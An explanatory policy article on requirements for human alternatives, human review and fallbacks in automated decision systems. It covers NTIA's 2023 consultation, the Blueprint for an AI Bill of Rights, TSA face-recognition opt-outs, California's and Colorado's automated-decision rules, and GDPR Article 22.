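# Requirements for human alternatives, consideration and fallbacks in automated AI systems

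## The proposal and where it came from

Many organisations use automated systems to make or shape decisions about people, such as who receives unemployment benefit, whose postal ballot counts and who keeps a job. Human alternatives, human consideration and fallbacks are three ways to keep help available to the people affected. A human alternative is a process run by people that someone can choose instead of the automated system. Human consideration means that a person with the power to change the outcome examines a particular case, before or after the decision takes effect. A fallback is the arrangement that takes over when the system fails or makes an error, or when someone switches it off.

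In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, opened a public consultation on how organisations might prove that their AI systems deserve trust. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions, the third of which listed eight goals that such proof might serve. Item (f) was that an AI system should have "adequate human alternatives, consideration, and fallbacks in place throughout the AI system lifecycle".

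NTIA asked what trade-offs exist among the eight goals and whether a single team or instrument could examine all of them, which was well short of proposing a rule. Item (f) appeared in a list with no explanation of its terms, so anyone who wanted to discuss it had to interpret it first.

### Item (f) and its neighbours

The first four goals concern what a system does. It should not contribute substantially to harmful discrimination or misinformation, and it should protect privacy and be legal, safe and effective. The other four concern the arrangements people make around the system, and each uses the word "adequate". Item (e) is adequate transparency and explanation. Item (g) is adequate consultation with the individuals affected by a system's outputs, and adequate means of contestation and redress. Item (h) is adequate management within the organisation that deploys the system, with clear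 lines of responsibility and the right skills.

Item (g) is the easiest to confuse with item (f), which covers contestation and redress. Contestation is a person's chance to dispute an output, and redress is putting the damage right. Neither strictly needs a human decision-maker. A lender could let refused applicants challenge the refusal through a web form, run each challenge through a second model, and reverse the refusal if the two models disagree. Those applicants would have contestation and redress of a sort without reaching a person. Conversely, a benefits office might keep clerks to process paper claims for anyone who dislikes the website, but offer no way to dispute a refusal. An appeal heard by a human falls under both items.

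Item (h) concerns a company's internal arrangements. A company could meet it by naming an executive who answers for its hiring software and employing well-qualified staff to run it, yet give applicants no way to speak to any of them. Still, item (f) relies on item (h) in practice, because a reviewer without training or clear authority can't provide a real review.

Two later questions bear on how anyone would check item (f). In question 16, NTIA asked at what stage and how often audits or assessments should take place, and what policy language would secure the right timing. It also asked whether they should cover only the technical characteristics of a model and its data or also the wider system around it. That choice largely determines whether they can check item (f), because a telephone line or an appeals desk is not part of a model, and someone who examined only the model could not report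 on either. NTIA leaned towards the broader scope, writing that the most useful reviews extend to governance and purpose, including whether the decision to use the technology at all was well considered.

Question 17 was about scope. NTIA asked how accountability measures should vary with the risk of the technology or of the setting, how to calculate that risk, and who should do the calculating. (The question opens with "How" and carries on with "If so", as though an earlier draft had asked whether risk should matter at all.)

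### The fifth principle of the Blueprint

The phrase in item (f) comes from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. The *Blueprint* set out five principles for automated systems. NTIA cited it and listed the principles, which closely match five of NTIA's eight goals: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". NTIA added the goals on misinformation, consultation with redress, and management.

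Under the fifth principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, where appropriate. They should have timely human consideration and a remedy, through a fallback and escalation process, if the system fails or errs or if they want to contest its effects on them. In sensitive domains such as criminal justice, employment, education and health, a person should also consider adverse or high-risk decisions. (Escalation means passing a case from the automated system to a person. An adverse decision denies, ends, reduces or worsens something that someone sought or had.)

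The reasons for the principle are clearest in the cases, drawn from press reports, in the White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, the chapter of guidance on putting it into practice. Colorado's unemployment system required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone, and people without one had no human option readily available. A fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged claims, and people lost wages and tax refunds without any chance to explain themselves to a person. The first case shows the lack of an alternative and the second a lack of consideration. In a third case, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. This case is more awkward for the principle because qualified people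 were present throughout and did not act.

NTIA made substantive changes to the Blueprint's wording. The Blueprint listed things a person "should be able to" do, and NTIA turned that entitlement into a condition that a reviewer could check. It also dropped "where appropriate" and added "adequate". The Blueprint included contesting a decision in its fifth principle, but NTIA moved it to item (g), so it is no longer clear whether "consideration" in item (f) includes appeals. NTIA's version also covers a longer period. The Blueprint called for human consideration and fallback for as long as the automated system is in use, whereas a lifecycle starts before anyone has built the system. NTIA gave no reasons for these changes, which may only be the result of condensing a page into a line.

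### Assessments and audits, developers and deployers

The most common ways to check a goal like item (f) are assessments and audits. NTIA noted that both terms appear in guidance, academic writing and regulation "without standard definition". Often an assessment is an organisation's own review of its system to identify risks or outcomes, and an audit is an external review of performance against accepted benchmarks at one point in time. But insiders or outsiders can carry out either one, and either can be continuous.

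The presence of fixed criteria therefore distinguishes an audit from an assessment better than who does the work. An assessment is a structured review of a system's risks and safeguards, often by the organisation itself. An audit is a review against set criteria, often by an outsider. An organisation could already assess its position under item (f). An employer, for example, could ask what happens to an applicant whom its screening software rejects by mistake. An auditor would first need written criteria for how soon a person must look at that applicant's case and what that person may change. NTIA warned that for some features of trustworthy AI, which it did not name, such agreed standards "may be difficult or impossible to create". It also reported a concern that reviews with too narrow a scope create a false sense of assurance. A review of item (f) would be too narrow, for example, if the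 reviewer checked that a policy document mentions appeals but did not contact the appeals desk.

The reviewer also needs to know whose arrangements to examine. A developer builds or supplies an AI system, and a deployer uses it on or for people. When a state agency buys fraud-detection software, the software company is the developer and the agency is the deployer. The distinction can be unclear, since a developer may train the tool on the customer's data, and the customer may use it in ways the developer did not foresee.

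Item (h) explicitly concerns the deploying organisation, while item (f) does not specify an organisation. Most of the work would fall to the deployer, who hires the clerks and answers the telephone, but the developer decides whether the software allows a clerk to reverse a result or pull a case out of the queue. If it does not, the deployer's reviewers can do little more than read the file. NTIA recognised the general difficulty that, where responsibility is split along the chain from developer to customer, auditors must decide whose decisions to examine and what the audit should cover.

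### Where the lifecycle ends

NTIA based its description of the lifecycle on one from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing and property for the federal government. The first of its three stages, pre-design, covers specifying the problem, identifying data and selecting the use. The second, design and development, covers choosing, training and testing a model. The last stage is deployment. Other federal agencies use much the same scheme, though the Department of Energy adds a stage for the model's performance.

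A list like that suits someone who wants to build a system well, but it works poorly for item (f) because almost everything item (f) covers happens after launch. People file claims, receive wrong answers and look for someone to talk to while the system is running. An organisation can staff an appeals desk generously in the first month and halve the staff in the second year, and a check at deployment would miss the cut.

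The requirements should address updates separately. NTIA quoted a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the data behind these systems can change over time, "sometimes significantly and unexpectedly". A retrained model may make different mistakes from the ones its reviewers have learned to catch. A new version can also break the process that sends difficult cases to a person.

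Retirement belongs on the list too. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had already counted "removing a system from use" among the possible results of testing and monitoring. When a system is retired, someone has to take over its unfinished cases, and people it wrongly refused before then still need somewhere to complain. Purchase is also included because many deployers buy a system ready-made. The lifecycle therefore runs from the decision to automate through design, purchase, testing, launch, operation, update and retirement.

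### What became of item (f)

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments and published its conclusions in March 2024. They included very little of item (f). According to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), about 1,250 of the comments came from individuals, and nearly half of those expressed alarm about generative AI and copyright. The other major themes among individuals were malicious or poorly controlled uses of AI and doubts about the people who build it and make policy for it, but not access to a human decision-maker.

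Human fallback does appear in a list of the subjects that commenters most often wanted evaluations to cover. Under a system's processes, Goodman listed "human control and oversight" together with "human fallback for individuals impacted by system outputs". One commenter, Lumeris, had asked for comprehensive evaluations to include human fallback. The list therefore includes one of the three terms, but groups it with oversight, which has a different purpose. Oversight keeps a system under the control of the organisation that runs it, whereas a fallback is for the person affected by the system, who may need it most when the organisation is satisfied with how the system is running.

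The description of trustworthy AI shifted in the same direction. In its 2023 consultation, NTIA listed "availability of human alternatives" among the attributes of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, fairness and privacy. A year later, Goodman wrote that the consultation had relied on NIST's list of attributes, which does not include human alternatives.

None of the report's eight recommendations mentions human alternatives, consideration or fallbacks. They cover audit guidelines, disclosure, liability, people and tools, research, independent evaluation, cross-sector capacity in government, and federal contracting. The closest is the sixth, which calls for agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems as needed. An agency following it could have made human fallback one of the criteria on its own initiative.

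Neither of NTIA's documents was binding. NTIA asked questions in the first and, in the second, recommended actions that other parts of government were free to ignore. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated in the Blueprint's disclaimer that the Blueprint was also non-binding, did not constitute US government policy and created no enforceable right.

When the Trump administration took office in January 2025, there was therefore no legally binding requirement here for it to repeal. The Blueprint is now in an archive of the Biden White House's web pages, under a banner that marks the material as historical and "frozen in time". In March 2026, Werner added a note to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (2024), an article for the AI audit firm BABL AI, saying that the new administration had taken a different direction on AI policy. Werner also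 ranks NTIA's report there among the most comprehensive federal efforts to define AI accountability, though an audit firm has some interest in reaching that judgement. On this evidence, item (f) no longer has an official sponsor in Washington, and its remaining use is as a short statement of what a check would have to look for.

### Four gaps in one sentence

NTIA left open four matters that anyone applying item (f) would have to settle.

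NTIA's sentence doesn't specify how to measure "adequate". A telephone line that someone answers after nine weeks and a desk in a city four hours away are both human alternatives. Whether either is adequate depends on what the person seeking help stands to lose in the meantime, how many others are waiting, and what the staff member can do. The Blueprint lists qualities that human consideration and fallback should have, including timeliness and accessibility, but NTIA's sentence includes none of them.

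The proposal does not define "alternatives", "consideration" or "fallbacks". "Human" plainly applies to "alternatives", but it may not apply to "fallbacks". The difference matters because a simpler program or a locked-down safe mode can take over from a failed system with nobody present. The White House had a person in mind, such as the building manager who opens the door when the card reader breaks. "Consideration" is also ambiguous, because the Blueprint uses it for both review after a decision and a person's judgement before a high-risk one. It is also unclear whether an organisation that does one of the three very well may skip another, though the "and" in the sentence suggests not.

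"Throughout the lifecycle" makes no sense if taken literally, because at the pre-design stage there are no applicants to offer an alternative to. The phrase might mean that the organisation must plan the arrangements from the start, that they must operate continuously from launch to retirement, or that someone must check them at every stage. These duties have different costs and fall partly on different organisations.

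The last question is which systems the sentence covers. NTIA adopted NIST's definition of an AI system, which includes any machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. It also adopted the Blueprint's test, under which an automated system is in scope if it could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. A parole risk score easily meets that test. A chatbot that helps someone draft a birthday speech presumably does not, and it is hard to say what human consideration of its output would involve. The same chatbot could meet the test if it told a claimant on a benefits office's website that she does not qualify, because she might then never apply, even though nobody had formally refused her anything.

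## Human alternatives to an automated system

People can want a human alternative before anything has gone wrong. A person with no complaint about a benefits website may prefer to deal with a clerk.

For the choice to be real, a person has to know that a human alternative exists and be able to use it. She must be able to choose it before or while the automated system handles her case. People must run the alternative and have the authority to complete the process, so a helper who can only sit beside her while she fills in the same web form doesn't count. The organisation may not penalise her for her choice, whether through a fee, a worse offer, a much longer wait or a reprimand.

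The ban on penalties for opting out is the hardest part to define, because a clerk will often be slower than a computer. In its guidance on the Blueprint, the White House asked for a human process that is timely and not "unreasonably burdensome", which leaves room for some delay, but it also wrote that people who opt out "will not be disadvantaged", which leaves room for less delay.

The White House called for a human alternative only where rights, opportunities or access are at stake and people can reasonably expect one. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024), a guide for people who build and run these systems, lists online translation and film recommendations as uses that don't need one. By contrast, it says that if a clinic screens patients for heart disease using a model with a known bias against one group, a patient from that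 group should be able to ask for a doctor instead. The guide also accepts having a doctor check the model's output, but that is human consideration rather than an alternative, because the model is still used to screen the patient.

### Refusals, accommodations and appeals

Refusing to share data is different from choosing a human over an automated system. A driver can stop an insurer's app from recording her location, but the insurer's software will still set her premium using whatever other data the insurer has. Another driver might happily share all the data as long as a person reads it.

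Disability accommodation overlaps more. The White House pointed out that the law may already require a human alternative as a "reasonable accommodation" for someone with a disability. But an accommodation depends on the person's disability and need not involve another human. A website that works with a screen reader may be enough. A human alternative is open to people who give no reason, which matters to someone who has no disability but can't use the automated route because she is poor or has no signal at home.

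Someone who appeals is asking a person to change an automated result, whereas someone who uses the human alternative never receives one.

### Colorado's smartphone requirement

The White House, relying on a May 2021 press report, wrote that many people lost access to unemployment benefits under Colorado's smartphone requirement because no human option was "readily available". The wording leaves open whether a human option existed that applicants could not find or reach, though that would have made little difference to those who needed the money.

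The software in this case checked the identity of people claiming unemployment benefit. It did not decide who deserved the benefit, but people without the right telephone never got a decision on their claims. A rule that covers only automated decisions could therefore miss this problem, and a right of appeal would be of little use to someone who had received no decision to appeal against.

A human alternative would have been fairly modest here: a clerk, in an office or on the telephone, who could examine an applicant's documents and record her identity as verified. The clerk must be able to record the verification, because she can't help the applicant if the benefits system accepts confirmation only from the app. Since fraudsters might choose whichever route had the weaker checks, the state would have reason to make the clerk's check strict, but not to leave the clerk out.

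Colorado may have been unusual. According to the White House, governments that automated access to benefits generally kept their older paper and telephone processes running.

### Face recognition at US airports

At many Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints in US airports, a camera photographs the traveller, and software compares the picture with the one on her identity document. A traveller who declines to be photographed goes through a manual identity check.

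As written, TSA's option to decline facial recognition is about as good as a human alternative gets. TSA's *Digital ID* page tells travellers that the photograph is optional, that they should decline before presenting their identity document, and that they won't lose their place in line. Its fact sheet *Facial Recognition Technology* adds that declining takes no longer and that travellers may do so "without recourse", presumably meaning without repercussions. Miller (2026) reported in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* on 29 November that travellers could still refuse, almost certainly without serious consequences.

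Travellers may not know that they can opt out. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analyses 420 responses to a survey by the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that wants TSA to halt the programme. The responses covered trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of the respondents, 55.5% had seen no sign about the right to opt out, and 99% said that no officer had told them of it. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 were unsure whether they had succeeded.

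Of the 174 people who did not ask to opt out, 83 did not know they could, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they had a chance to speak, 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences, and only eight simply chose not to. Some of those fears had a basis, since 27 travellers described extra manual screening after they opted out, and the delay contributed to one of them missing a flight. In another case, an officer closed her lane, spent about ten minutes on the manual check and advised the traveller to allow the photograph next time. Other travellers had no trouble, including one whose officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me."

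The League circulated the survey through its own website, newsletters and social media, so these percentages don't represent travellers in general. People with a bad experience had more reason to respond, which probably inflates the share who reported mistreatment. The League was also running a campaign to tell people about the opt-out, so its respondents were probably more likely than most passengers to know about it, and the share of all passengers who don't know could well be higher than the survey found. Official complaints are no better a guide, because TSA's complaint process had no category for face recognition. TSA identified only 97 complaints about it between May 2023 and February 2024, when it was receiving about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day.

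The signs may be part of the problem. According to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*, which summarises a study by a scholar named Redmon, many airport signs refer to "biometric identity technology" and never mention face recognition. Redmon concluded that the ability to decline often exists only in theory. That seems too strong, since the League found that most travellers who asked to decline were allowed to, but it is true for those who never learn they have a choice.

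A traveller may want to decline facial recognition for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as data security. Cope and Ladun (2026) report in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* that the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data. Travellers who choose the manual check may still have data collected. A few respondents to the League's survey noticed that officers still scanned their identity documents, including the photograph, and ten said that the cameras pointed at the queue.

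TSA is also introducing automated biometric gates, according to *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026). A staffed desk already has someone who can do the manual check. If a gate replaces the desk, TSA will have to station someone nearby for travellers who decline biometrics.

At the border, whether a traveller may opt out of face comparison depends on citizenship. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the checks under a rule that took effect on 26 December 2025. US citizens may opt out, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens* explains. *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure From the United States* (2025) sets out the Department of Homeland Security's claimed authority to require biometrics from non-citizens. An officer may still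 step in as a fallback if the software fails to recognise a non-citizen, but the traveller has no right to ask for this in advance.

Even citizens have found the option hard to use. Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025) noted that oversight reports had criticised the signs, and that the department acknowledged complaints from citizens who said staff had told them they couldn't board without a scan. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit program, CBP to photograph all noncitizens* noted that shared cameras often photograph everyone who walks past, so a citizen may be in the system before she has read the sign.

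### Asking for a person

A caller who presses zero to leave an automated menu is choosing a human alternative partway through. The White House presented this as a practice that many companies had kept, along with chatbots that pass complicated requests to support staff. Passing on a request because the software can't handle it is escalation, whereas a human alternative must transfer callers when they ask, even if the software could have handled the request.

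Whether a company offers a real human alternative also depends on what the person who answers can do. A caller whose refund was refused by a chatbot has reached a real alternative if the agent can refund the fare, but not if the agent can only read out the chatbot's refusal.

Some laws now guarantee access to a person. Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service bars large companies and providers of basic services from relying on automated answering alone. Customers may ask for a person, and companies must answer the great majority of such calls within three minutes on average. The law took effect at the end of December 2025 and gives companies a year to adapt. Its time limit lets inspectors measure compliance with an otherwise vague duty not to penalise callers.

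The European Union has a narrower right for financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online. Under Directive 2023/2673, whose rules have applied since 19 June 2026, a customer dealing with a chatbot, automated adviser or similar tool can ask for a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The purpose is to have someone explain the product. A borrower could ask what a clause means, but the right doesn't require the lender to have a person assess her application.

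Comparable US measures have not gone beyond proposals. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the Biden administration left office without issuing it. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service and to transfer callers, on request, to an agent in the United States. As its name suggests, the bill was meant to protect jobs as much as to help callers. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

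### California's rules from January 2027

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will give people more than a right to talk to someone. They will have a right, with large exceptions, to stop certain automated systems from making decisions about them. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issued the rules, which apply to what it calls automated decision-making technology.

California's regulations cover only some businesses. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a company is covered if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The underlying privacy act generally does not apply to government agencies or nonprofits, as the CPPA noted in a fact sheet on an earlier draft of the regulations.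 A state unemployment office that requires a smartphone would therefore not be covered.

The decision must also be "significant", which the definition quoted by PYMNTS limits to the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contracting opportunities or pay, or healthcare. The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with any other information relevant to the case, and has the power to decide differently.

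The CPPA's earlier *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) was broader and included technology that merely "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) objected that the draft exceeded the agency's legal powers and would harm consumers, and the agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism. It later defended the change on the ground that it considers decisions without human involvement the higher-risk use. A business can therefore avoid the rules altogether by involving a competent person with real authority in every decision. This is better for applicants than an opt-out if that person properly considers each case. A business whose reviewer approves whatever the system produces remains subject to the rules, but an applicant would struggle to find out that this was happening.

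A business still in scope must give notice no later than when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must explain the right to opt out, how the technology works and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. The business may not retaliate. It must offer at least two ways to opt out, such as an online form and a telephone number, according to the National Law Review. These duties cover most of what a human alternative needs, including an explanation of what happens to people who say no, which several airport travellers had asked about.

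The exceptions are broad, however. A business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. It also need not offer one for hiring or admission decisions if it uses the technology solely to assess a person's ability to perform, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception applies to allocating work and setting pay. A job applicant rejected by screening software may therefore have no right to opt out or appeal.

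Colorado's law on the same subject takes effect the same day and covers more organisations, as well as insurance and public benefits. But it requires only a general notice beforehand, and its more detailed rights apply after an adverse outcome.

### When an appeal replaces the opt-out

A business that can choose between offering an opt-out and an appeal will often prefer the appeal, because it lets the software handle every case first. Some applicants should prefer it too. To use an opt-out well, a person has to guess in advance that the software will treat her badly, and most people have no way to know. With an appeal, she can wait for the result, and in California she can also request information about how the technology produced it.

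Appeals also direct staff to the decisions more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, a lender receives 10,000 applications and its software refuses 2,000 of them, 100 wrongly. If 3% of applicants opt out without knowing how the software would have decided, staff must decide 300 cases from scratch and will prevent about three wrongful refusals. If instead a tenth of the refused applicants appeal, staff must review 200 cases, about ten of which are wrongful refusals, even if people with good cases are no more likely to appeal than others. Appeals will correct more errors per case reviewed whenever errors are rare and hard to foresee.

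An opt-out is more useful when people can foresee the error. A voter with a hyphenated name may know that signature-matching software tends to reject her, and the patient at the heart clinic may know of the model's bias. An opt-out lets them avoid the mistake, whereas with an appeal they suffer it first and then spend time correcting it. Even a successful appeal is of little use if it comes two weeks after the person needed a flat.

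An appeal also can't undo the processing of personal information, and control over that processing is an odd thing for a privacy rule to give up. The reviewer will usually see the software's conclusion before forming her own view. An appeal doesn't help people who never get as far as a decision, like the Colorado applicants without smartphones. If people need something such as a device, an account or a scan to start using an automated system, the organisation needs to offer an alternative at that stage, whatever it offers afterwards.

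### Cost, bias and idle desks

Oesterling and colleagues, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped to write the Blueprint, call adding a human alternative "relatively straightforward" because anyone who deploys an automated system can add an option to select a human operator. The option is easy to add but can be harder to make work. TSA had close to the easiest case imaginable, with a trained officer already standing beside each camera, yet in the League's survey roughly one in eight of those who asked to opt out failed to do so. An organisation that has dismissed its clerks must also hire and train people before it can offer a human alternative.

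Cost is the most obvious objection to requiring a human alternative, since organisations often automate to employ fewer people. A human route reduces the saving, and customers who never use it help pay for it. The usual reply is that part of the saving was never real, because the organisation had shifted work onto the people its system does not suit. This reply is persuasive for unemployment benefit, where an excluded applicant may have no other income, but weaker for a streaming service's billing queries. California accepts the cost objection for many small businesses by exempting those below its revenue and data thresholds, though a small landlord's software can shut someone out of a home just as a large landlord's can.

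A more serious worry is that the human route may be worse for the people who take it. A loan officer may be slower than the software, less consistent and more prejudiced, and if older or poorer applicants are the ones who opt out, they will get the worse service. The White House accepted that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer" and called for training and assessment to limit bias in the human parts of a system. Oesterling and colleagues recommend that organisations tell people the waiting times, accuracy and consistency of both routes so that they can make an informed choice. Disclosure helps only if someone has measured the human route, and many organisations have never tested their clerks as they would test a model. Even with disclosure, some people will distrust the software and choose the human route when the software is fairer and more accurate. The organisation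 can warn them, but it can't stop them if the choice is real.

A human route that hardly anyone uses is hard to keep open. Two clerks who handle a few paper claims a week, for example, are expensive per claim and will slowly forget how to do the job, until a manager closes the desk for lack of demand. But low demand is poor evidence that nobody needs the desk. Nearly half of the travellers in the League's survey who did not ask to opt out had not known that they could. Oesterling and colleagues add that people may hold back because they think a machine is impartial or can't make mistakes. They cite research in which explanations, even misleading ones, raised users' trust almost tenfold. An organisation should therefore find out whether people know about the human route before it cuts the staff.

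The clerks who provide the human alternative could also hear appeals and cover for the system during an outage, which would keep their skills in use and spread the cost. They could also take cases with uncertain results if the software is set up to refer them. Oesterling and colleagues note that such referral reduces errors overall but may widen the gaps between groups, so it can't replace a human alternative open to everyone.

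An organisation would find it hard to estimate how many clerks it needs, because researchers have mostly studied people and automated systems working together on a decision. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that using the two as alternatives is "less studied", and that it is unclear how offering a human route changes how people use the automated one. It might draw away a large share of users, or it might reassure people enough that more stay with the software.

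## Human consideration of an automated decision

Most people will not choose a human alternative, because they don't know about it or because the automated system suits them well enough. Human consideration protects them when the system gets their case wrong, and an organisation can provide it before or after the decision takes effect.

A benefits office that reviews decisions beforehand might have a clerk read every refusal the software proposes and send out only those she agrees with. If the office reviews on request instead, it sends out every refusal and the clerk reads only those that people dispute. Review beforehand can prevent wrongful refusals from reaching anyone, including people who would never complain, but the clerk spends most of her time on decisions that nobody would have disputed. Few people ask for a review, so review on request costs less but leaves many wrongful refusals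 uncorrected.

Organisations can blur the difference between human review before a decision and human review after it. If a delivery company's software blocks a driver's account on Monday and a manager confirms the block on Thursday, the company may say that a person reviewed the case before the final decision. But the driver has already lost three days' pay by the time the manager reviews her case.

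### Oversight and explanation

An organisation can supervise an automated system closely without anyone considering any individual case. Suppose staff monitoring a benefits system notice that refusals have doubled in one county, trace the rise to a faulty address file and switch the software off. This protects future claimants, but the earlier refusals stand until someone reopens those cases.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) notes that Article 14 of the Act covers awareness of a system's limitations and, where appropriate, the ability to disregard, override or stop an output. Staff who override an output are considering an individual case, so oversight overlaps with human consideration. But Article 14 concerns what staff can do, and it gives a person affected by a decision no right to have them review it. Crick, a UK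 government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, similarly writes that the operator "is not the only human who matters".

An explanation tells someone why the system reached its result, but may not change it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply such an explanation. A person who receives one may learn that the agency has an old address or someone else's debt on file, which gives them a much stronger case if a reviewer is available to consider it.

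### Colorado's definition of a real review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "meaningful human review" of automated decisions in unusual detail. The law passed in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must have training in conducting the review, authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also consider relevant, available primary evidence and must not default to the output.

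The reviewer's authority is the easiest of these to check, at least formally. But the deployer designates the reviewer, and the definition doesn't bar it from designating the employee who made the original decision, or one whose bonus depends on keeping costs down.

The law doesn't define primary evidence, but presumably it means the underlying material, such as a payslip, rather than the software's summary of it. If a lender's software reads a salary of $52,000 as $5,200, a reviewer who sees only the risk score and the recorded income will find them consistent. The payslip would show her the mistake. The duty covers only "available" evidence, which suggests that she need not look for evidence the lender doesn't hold. The applicant can ask the lender to correct inaccurate personal data, but not an opinion, a prediction or a score.

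The law sets no minimum length or content for training. Its ban on defaulting to the output targets automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This ban will be the hardest part to enforce, because how often a reviewer agrees with the system is weak evidence of how carefully she checked its decisions. If 92% of a system's refusals are correct, a perfect reviewer will uphold 92% of them, and a reviewer who never opens a file will uphold all of them. An inspector who sees only that a reviewer upheld 97% can't tell whether the reviewer was careless or the system was unusually accurate that month.

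The information requirement covers the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it. The reviewer doesn't need source code or trade secrets. Much of the required information has to come from the developer, who must give deployers instructions for meaningful human review and enough information to write the notices the law requires. The law does not expressly require the developer to supply the principal factors behind each output, so a deployer would be wise to add that duty to the contract.

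The definition is stronger than the right attached to it. After an adverse decision, the deployer has thirty days to tell the person what part the technology played and what her rights are. She may then ask for a meaningful human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law doesn't define that phrase or set a deadline for the review. A lender could argue that an hour of staff time is commercially unreasonable for a $200 loan, though $200 may matter a great deal to the borrower. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the right by 1 January 2027, and those rules could define the phrase and set a deadline.

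Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the company sixty days to fix the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time position.

### The doctors who were afraid to override

The doctors treating the hospital patient whose medication history the software had confused with her dog's satisfied much of Colorado's definition. Colorado exempts most healthcare providers from these duties, but the definition still works as a test. The doctors presumably had the authority to prescribe pain relief, and the patient's explanation of the error gave them evidence that the record was wrong. In effect, though, they defaulted to the software's output.

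The White House did not say what the doctors feared, but they may have feared blame. A doctor who follows a warning and leaves a patient in pain can blame the software, but one who overrides it is held responsible herself if the patient comes to harm. If blame was the fear, more training would have changed little. The hospital would have had to assure its doctors beforehand that it would support a reasonable override. Someone would also have had to correct the record, or the next doctor would have seen the same warning.

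Crick covers this problem better than Colorado's legislature does. He writes that a reviewer needs "genuine permission and practical power" to act on her own judgement in the time available, and that an override provides little assurance if the organisation discourages its use in practice. Colorado's requirement that the reviewer have authority could cover this if the attorney general reads it broadly, but on a narrow reading, a line in a job description is enough to meet it.

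### Article 22 and the meaning of "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. One of the regulation's examples of a similarly significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

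An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". They also read the article as a prohibition that protects people whether or not they object.

Article 22 makes an exception if a decision by automated means alone is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore contains both forms of human consideration, requiring a person's judgement beforehand by default and review on request under the contract and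 consent exceptions. The right to give a point of view, which Colorado's law doesn't expressly offer, would matter to anyone whose circumstances aren't in the file.

The Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could go unprotected, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would say it had made no decision.

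The ruling affects what "solely" means as well as who is responsible. A score still falls under Article 22 if a bank employee simply signs every refusal based on it. An employee who rejects everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, whereas one who weighs it against income, savings and a conversation with the applicant probably does not. Many lenders will fall between these two cases, and the boundary is still uncertain.

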